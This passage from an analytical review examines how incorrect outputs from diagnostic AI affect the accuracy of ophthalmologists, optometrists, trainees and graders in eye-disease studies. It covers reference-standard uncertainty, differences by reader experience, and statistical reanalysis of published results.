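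Six of these photographs appear in the study's supplement. In two, both clinicians saw microaneurysms, and in one of those, hard exudates as well. In another two, they found only a single microaneurysm and disagreed about whether that was enough for DR. The marks in the last two were probably material floating in the gel of the eye.

On a strict reading of the grading rules, several of these outputs were not errors, since microaneurysms alone are enough for mild DR and the experiment counted mild disease as DR. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* sets out the more explicit English screening scheme, which classes an eye with any microaneurysm, haemorrhage or exudate as having background retinopathy. The clinicians who wanted to see more lesions were applying their own threshold.

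This makes the reader experiment, which detected no significant loss on wrong outputs, harder to interpret. If two of its five false alarms really showed mild DR, the study scored all six readers' answers on those two photographs backwards. That would affect 12 of the 90 answers on wrong outputs in each condition. Unaided readers who reported disease in supposedly healthy eyes may sometimes have been right too.

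The check was limited because it covered only confident false alarms and because the boxes directed the clinicians to the marks that had triggered the model. The researchers do not report a similar check of the model's misses, which made up 10 of the 15 wrong outputs. If the original grader mistook a speck of dust for a microaneurysm in one of those cases, the model's "no DR" was correct, and a reader who accepted it was not misled.

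### A trace of membrane at Moorfields

The Moorfields optometrists had less information about each patient than the ophthalmologist whose in-person diagnosis was the reference. A consultant judged half of the cases to be ambiguous on the scan.

The clearest example is the scan graded "normal" on which seven optometrists who saw the overlay diagnosed an epiretinal membrane. The study scored them as wrong, but Carmichael and colleagues say that both "membrane" and "normal" are acceptable answers when only a trace of membrane is present. "Membrane" describes what is detectable, and "normal" describes what is clinically important.

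Accepting both answers as correct would reduce the harm from the overlay but not remove it. On correctly diagnosed patients, the difference between the two AI formats would shrink from 25 right answers to 18 or 19, depending on the answer from the one optometrist who dissented without the overlay.

Carmichael and colleagues add that even a specialist might have read the scan with dry macular degeneration as the wet form. Accepting that answer too would leave a difference of only seven to nine, but it is harder to justify, because the dry and wet forms need different care, whereas a trace of membrane needs none.

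A reasonable answer can also look wrong when the reference is based on more information than readers had. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to inject eyes with wet macular degeneration. The AI had only the current scan, while the doctors also had earlier scans and clinical records. Senior specialists reviewed the 72 disputed cases with all this information and changed the original decision in 12.

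One analysis left out cases where factors such as a patient's refusal had settled the decision. In the 412 examinations it included, the AI appeared to be wrong in 47. In 19 of the 47, the specialists' verdict had depended on earlier scans or clinical history, or the image was poor. In these cases, a reader who saw only the current scan and agreed with the AI might have given the best answer the scan allowed.

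### Agreed diagnoses and single red dots

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by fabricating AI errors on images with an agreed diagnosis. In the corneal experiment, the specialists and the unaltered AI agreed on every photograph, so wrong labels probably don't explain the 18-point loss.

The reference in the glaucoma experiment is less certain, although it came from a visual field test instead of a grader's opinion. *The definition of glaucomatous optic neuropathy*, a summary of expert workshops, notes that no perfect reference standard exists for glaucoma's damage to the optic nerve. If an eye was close to the cut-off between two levels, a slightly different test result could also have made a "wrong" label right.

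In DR, the reference grade is most reliable for advanced disease. In Google's study, the specialists agreed that 66 eyes had severe or proliferative DR, and the ophthalmologists' majority grade was moderate or worse for every one. If an AI clears such an eye and a reader agrees, the reference grade is unlikely to be wrong.

Graders overlook microaneurysms, mistake dust for them, confuse them with small haemorrhages and disagree about whether one is enough for a diagnosis. If no panel could agree on the right grade for a photograph, researchers could still measure how strongly readers follow the AI by giving different readers different AI labels for it, but they could not tell which readers had been misled.

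## Which readers lose most

In the corneal experiment, wrong AI outputs reduced accuracy most among ophthalmologists in the middle of the experience range. Board-certified doctors who did not specialise in the cornea lost 28.5 percentage points of accuracy on the photographs the AI got wrong, compared with 20.4 points for residents and 7.1 for corneal specialists. Less experienced readers also followed the AI more readily in some other eye studies, but only the corneal researchers published each group's accuracy with and without the AI on the images it got wrong.

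The table below collects the comparisons of readers by training and experience. One comes from a study in which 21 clinicians graded diabetic retinopathy (DR) with and without AI, as summarised in the review *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Study and measure | Less experienced or specialised | In between | More experienced or specialised |
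|---|---|---|---|
| Corneal photographs: accuracy on wrong outputs, alone and then with AI | Residents: 53.1%, 32.7% | Other board-certified ophthalmologists: 58.7%, 30.2% | Corneal specialists: 60.3%, 53.2% |
| Glaucoma photographs: accuracy with AI when it was right and when it was wrong | Trainees: 66.5%, 41.5% | | Experts: 62.3%, 52.7% |
| The same, healthy eyes only | Trainees: 84.6%, 51.5% | | Experts: 89.7%, 81.0% |
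| OCT scans at Moorfields: accuracy on all scans | 15 less experienced optometrists | | 15 more experienced optometrists; no significant difference (P = 0.24) |
| ReVision: answers changed when the AI's first choice disagreed | Trainees: 75.4% | | Experts: 42.6% |
| Google's DR experiment: accuracy relative to the model | General ophthalmologists: lower alone, about equal with AI | | Retina specialists: about equal alone, higher with AI |
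| DR grading by 21 clinicians: accuracy on all photographs, alone and then with AI | Primary care physicians: 79.9%, 85.7% | Residents: 81.2%, 88.7% | Attending ophthalmologists: 81.4%, 88.1% |

Only the corneal figures directly measure L, the loss on wrong outputs. The glaucoma figures are right-wrong gaps, and the others either average over all images or count changed answers without separating good changes from bad ones.

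### Corneal specialists and other ophthalmologists

The seven corneal specialists had an average of 14.7 years in ophthalmology, compared with 7.4 for the seven other board-certified ophthalmologists and 2.9 for the nine residents. The other ophthalmologists lost more than the residents despite having more experience. Six of the seven specialised in glaucoma, cataract or eye tumours, so they were working outside their own field. Knowledge of the cornea may therefore matter more than years in ophthalmology, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two because the corneal specialists also had about twice as many years of experience as the other ophthalmologists.

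The corneal specialists' accuracy fell by 7 points, with a 95% range from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 16. Maehara and colleagues conclude that the specialists were not misled, because the fall was not significant (P = 0.11), but seven specialists are too few to show that. On fungal keratitis, their accuracy fell from 81% to 57%, the same 24-point drop as in the middle group. That is only five fewer right answers out of 21, but it gives no reason to think that specialists can ignore the risk.

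The doctors who lost most from wrong outputs also gained more from right ones. Each group's average gain, G, comes from the published results for each disease. The net-effect formula then uses G to calculate the expected change at CorneAI's error rates, which are 14% for all nine conditions and 27% for keratitis alone.

| Percentage points, except break-even rate | Gain, G | Loss, L | Break-even error rate | Net change at 14% errors | Net change at 27% errors |
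|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corneal specialists | 5.1 | 7.1 | 42% | +3.4 | +1.8 |
| Other board-certified ophthalmologists | 12.1 | 28.5 | 30% | +6.4 | +1.1 |
| Residents | 10.5 | 20.4 | 34% | +6.2 | +2.2 |

At the lower error rate, the two groups most vulnerable to wrong outputs would still benefit most from the system overall. At the higher rate, the middle group would no longer benefit more than the specialists. These projections have all the uncertainty of the pooled ones, and each figure is based on fewer readers.

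### Why two significance tests do not show a difference

In the corneal results, the loss was significant in two groups but not in the third, the specialists. These significance tests compare each group's loss with zero, not with the other groups' losses, so they do not prove that specialists resist wrong outputs better than others.

Suppose that group A loses 9 points and group B loses 7, each with a standard error of 4. The loss is significant in group A (P = 0.02) but not in group B (P = 0.08), although the two losses are almost the same. The relevant test divides the difference between the losses by its own standard error:

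z = (L₁ − L₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Here the ratio is 2/5.7, or about 0.35, which gives a P-value of about 0.7. Statisticians call this an interaction test because it checks whether the effect of the AI's output depends on the reader's background.

Maehara and colleagues do not report a test of whether the groups' losses differed. They found that the specialists were more accurate than the other groups when the AI was wrong (P = 0.039), but that compares final accuracy, not how far each group fell. The published percentages allow a rough test if every answer is treated as independent. The middle group lost 21 points more than the specialists, with a 95% range of about 4 to 38. This suggests a real difference, but the result depends on how the losses are calculated. Averaging the results for the individual diseases gives slightly different losses, 26.2 points for the middle group and 10.3 for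 the specialists, and the range for the difference then runs from −1 to 33, which includes zero. The middle group lost 8 points more than the residents, with a margin of about 16 points either way, so chance could easily explain why the middle group came out worst.

A proper test would need each reader's answers to the same wrong outputs with and without the AI. It would also have to allow for the fact that one reader's answers tend to resemble each other, as do different readers' answers to one photograph. Above all, it would need more readers. When a reader judges 18 mislabelled images twice and is right about half the time, chance alone gives individual losses a standard deviation of about 17 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, a study needs about

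n = 2 × (2.8 × 17 / d)²

readers in each. For a 10-point difference, that is about 45 readers per group. With seven per group, the corneal experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. Doubling the number of wrong outputs per reader would roughly halve the number of readers required, provided that readers within a group do not differ much in how they respond to the AI.

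### Trainees and experts grading glaucoma

In the glaucoma experiment, the right-wrong gap was 25 points for trainees and about 10 for experts. The experts had at least five years of clinical experience and a specialist qualification, while the trainees were still working towards one. The experts too did significantly worse when the AI was wrong (P = 0.017 for all the photographs together). Kashiwagi and colleagues write that the experts' differences were not statistically significant, but that is true only when each level of severity is taken separately.

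It is harder to say how much accuracy each group lost, because the researchers do not publish the groups' first-round accuracy on the photographs that later received wrong labels. They report a "rate of improvement for images with correct responses" of 24.9 points for trainees and 9.7 for experts. If this means the gain on correctly labeled photographs, combining it with each group's overall improvement gives an estimate for the wrongly labeled ones: trainees lost about 11 points and experts gained about 6.

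This estimate is probably wrong. The two reported gains are almost identical to the differences between accuracy on right and wrong outputs (66.5 − 41.5 = 25.0 for trainees and 62.3 − 52.7 = 9.6 for experts), so the researchers seem to have subtracted accuracy on wrong outputs instead of first-round accuracy. The estimate also oddly implies that, without AI, the mislabelled photographs would have been easier than the rest for trainees (52% against 42%) but harder for experts (47% against 53%).

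A safer estimate uses only the totals and assumes that the mislabelled photographs were as hard as the others. For trainees,

accuracy in the second round = 0.7 × 66.5 + 0.3 × 41.5 = 59.0%

accuracy in the first round = 59.0 − 14.2 = 44.8%

L = 44.8 − 41.5 = 3.3 points.

The same steps give experts a first-round accuracy of 50.8% and a loss of −1.9 points, so they did slightly better on the mislabelled photographs than they had without AI. The estimated losses differ by about 5 points, with a margin of error of at least 5 or 6 points. If trainees learned more than experts from seeing the photographs twice, the true difference is larger than estimated.

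The results for healthy eyes are more worrying. When the fictitious AI called a healthy eye glaucomatous, trainees correctly rejected the label in 51.5% of answers and experts in 81.0%. Neither group's overall accuracy on healthy eyes changed significantly between the rounds. If it did not change at all, trainees working alone would have got about 75% of these eyes right and experts about 87%, which implies that false alarms lowered their accuracy by roughly 23 and 6 points. This is a strong assumption, and only nine healthy eyes carried wrong labels, but trainees' small average loss could hide a large one on false alarms. In a screening service that employs junior readers, these errors would keep causing unnecessary referrals.

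### Optometrists, retina specialists and residents

Carmichael and colleagues tested whether the effect of the display format depended on the experience of the optometrists at Moorfields, and found no significant evidence that it did (P = 0.164). They suggest that incorrect outputs influence all users equally. Their data cannot support a conclusion that strong, because the test covered all scans, not only those the AI misdiagnosed. Each experience group gave 45 answers to wrong diagnoses in each AI format. Even with perfectly matched patients, that would leave a margin of error of about 28 percentage points on the difference between the groups' losses in accuracy.

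The two groups may also have been too alike. All 30 optometrists worked at Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital, and the researchers divided them by their experience in its retina clinics, without requiring a minimum number of years. A less experienced optometrist there may have seen more retinal scans than a typical high-street optometrist with a long career.

The ReVision study included a wider range of experience, from graduate students with under three years of clinical experience to chief physicians with up to 25. When the AI's first choice contradicted their own, the seven trainees changed their answer 75.4% of the time and the nine experts 42.6%. These rates include both correct and incorrect AI suggestions, so they do not show that trainees were misled more often. Trainees were wrong on nearly half the photographs before seeing the AI's suggestions, so they had more reason than the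 experts to change their answers.

The trainees' willingness to switch helped them in this test. Their accuracy rose from 51.5% to 75.5%, and every group finished between 72% and 76%. The experts gained about nine percentage points (Guo and colleagues give the improvement as 14.1%, which must be relative to the experts' starting accuracy). With a less accurate model, the same willingness to switch would have hurt the trainees' accuracy more.

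In Google's experiment, retina specialists working alone matched the model, according to Modern Retina. With assistance they exceeded it, so they must have combined its correct answers with some of their own. General ophthalmologists only reached the model's level with assistance, but they did not necessarily copy it. They could have rejected some of its errors and also some of its correct grades. The researchers did not publish either group's results for the photographs the model got wrong.

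Zhang and colleagues describe 21 clinicians whose gains from AI help did not clearly depend on expertise. Primary care physicians improved by 5.8 points, residents by 7.5 and attending ophthalmologists by 6.7. The three groups were almost equally accurate without help, which may be why the AI helped them about equally.

*Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (Noriega, Meizner and colleagues, 2021) tested 17 retina residents in Mexico, with mixed results. Each resident decided whether photographs showed referable DR, first reading 15 without AI, then 30 more with the AI's answer shown either by itself or with its confidence and a heatmap.

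| Residents' average results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| AI's answer | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| AI's answer, confidence and heatmap | 91.5% | 79.0% |

With the fuller display, the residents raised false alarms on about 21% of non-referable eyes, roughly twice the AI's rate of 10%, so at least half of those false alarms were on eyes that the AI had correctly cleared. This looks like the overcalling in Google's experiment, where specificity fell by only 1.1 points with heatmaps. Residents may be more prone to it than qualified ophthalmologists, but the two studies used different systems and patients, and with so few readings the 7.8-point drop could be due to chance. Noriega and colleagues do not break the results down by year of training, and 12 of the 17 residents were in the same year anyway.

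### Skill, trust and the ability to check

The simplest explanation for larger losses is that some readers are less skilled without AI, since a reader who is unsure of an answer has less reason to defend it. But weaker readers also have fewer right answers to lose, and the corneal results do not fit a simple link between skill and loss. On the photographs later shown with wrong AI outputs, the middle group scored 58.7% alone, almost the same as the specialists' 60.3%, yet it lost four times as much.

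*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same pattern more clearly in brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, and the AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable. With the false alarm shown, this fell to 23.3% among the inexperienced and stayed at 63.3% among the very experienced. Among moderately experienced readers, it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. There were only 30 readings per group in each condition, but the inexperienced and very experienced readers had the same results without the AI, so unassisted skill on these scans cannot explain the 40-point difference between them.

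Groups with similar scores can still differ in knowledge. With only two possible answers, a doctor who guesses will be right half the time, so the 58.7% score may include more lucky guesses, and fewer answers based on recognised signs, than the specialists' 60.3%. On the easier corneal photographs, where guessing matters less, specialists working alone scored 91% and the other two groups scored about 80%.

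Greater trust in the AI is another possible explanation. At Moorfields, the less experienced optometrists trusted the AI more (P = 0.038) and were less confident in their own diagnoses (P = 0.012), but there is no sign that they agreed with it more often. Carmichael and colleagues report a P-value of 0.080 for that comparison, which would be close to significant, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.80. Reported trust may be a poor predictor of what people do with a particular scan.

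The corneal results also give rough evidence against the trust explanation, that specialists simply distrusted the AI. Specialists seem to have accepted good advice about as readily as the other readers and rejected much more of the bad. When CorneAI was right, its help removed 55% of the specialists' errors, 61% of the middle group's and 50% of the residents'. When it was wrong, the specialists lost a net 12% of their right answers, the middle group 49% and the residents 38%. The 55% is imprecise because specialists made few errors on the easier photographs, but general distrust should have made them ignore the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

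The remaining explanation, readers' ability to check the AI's output, fits the evidence best. To reject a false alarm, a reader has to recognise what the AI has mislabelled as disease. One of the false aneurysms was an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. An inexperienced reader working alone might pass over it, but once the AI has marked it as an aneurysm, only someone who knows the variant can dismiss it with confidence. The trainees who accepted false glaucoma labels on healthy eyes may have had the same difficulty, since healthy optic nerves vary a good deal in appearance.

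This would also explain why the middle group in the corneal experiment did no better than the residents. General experience helps a doctor recognise common diseases, but telling an infection from an immune reaction in a difficult cornea may take knowledge that a glaucoma surgeon does not use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar result from Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly, much closer to the inexperienced readers' score than to the very experienced readers' score.

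None of these studies set out to separate the three explanations. Researchers could do so by measuring each reader's unassisted skill on similar images, telling some readers that the AI is highly accurate and others that it often errs, and asking everyone to point to the sign that supports or contradicts its answer. An honest warning would reduce the losses if they depended mainly on trust, but readers would need training in the features the AI tends to misread if the losses depended on their ability to check the AI's answers.

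### Graders whom researchers have hardly tested

Nurses, technicians and other trained graders read many of the photographs in DR screening, but no published experiment appears to measure how much wrong AI output harms their readings. The trained graders in Li and colleagues' comparison never saw the algorithm's answers. Other researchers have tested non-specialist doctors with AI assistance. In Kim and Song's study, one of the four physicians had more than twice as many answers worsen as any of the others. Differences that large between individuals make it risky to generalise from a few people to a profession.

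Optometrists have taken part in larger studies, but those used OCT scans and glaucoma records. The eye studies here did not give optometrists and ophthalmologists the same wrong outputs, so they cannot show which profession loses more.

The closest evidence on nurses comes from outside eye care. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports how accurately clinicians diagnosed cases that an AI got wrong. Physicians' accuracy fell from 64% alone to 58% with the AI. Accuracy fell from 68% to 45% in a group labelled "APP", presumably advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The 95% range for the 45% figure runs from 22% to 70%, so the difference between the professions is very uncertain. Clinicians with and without previous experience of AI lost about the same amount, 9 and 10 points.

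Unlike nurse practitioners, screening graders do a narrow task many times a day. A grader who has examined thousands of photographs for microaneurysms may reject a false one more reliably than a general ophthalmologist. But the same grader may know little about other retinal diseases, and so may be more likely to accept a false alarm caused by one of them, such as the late macular degeneration that Li and colleagues' algorithm sometimes mistook for DR.
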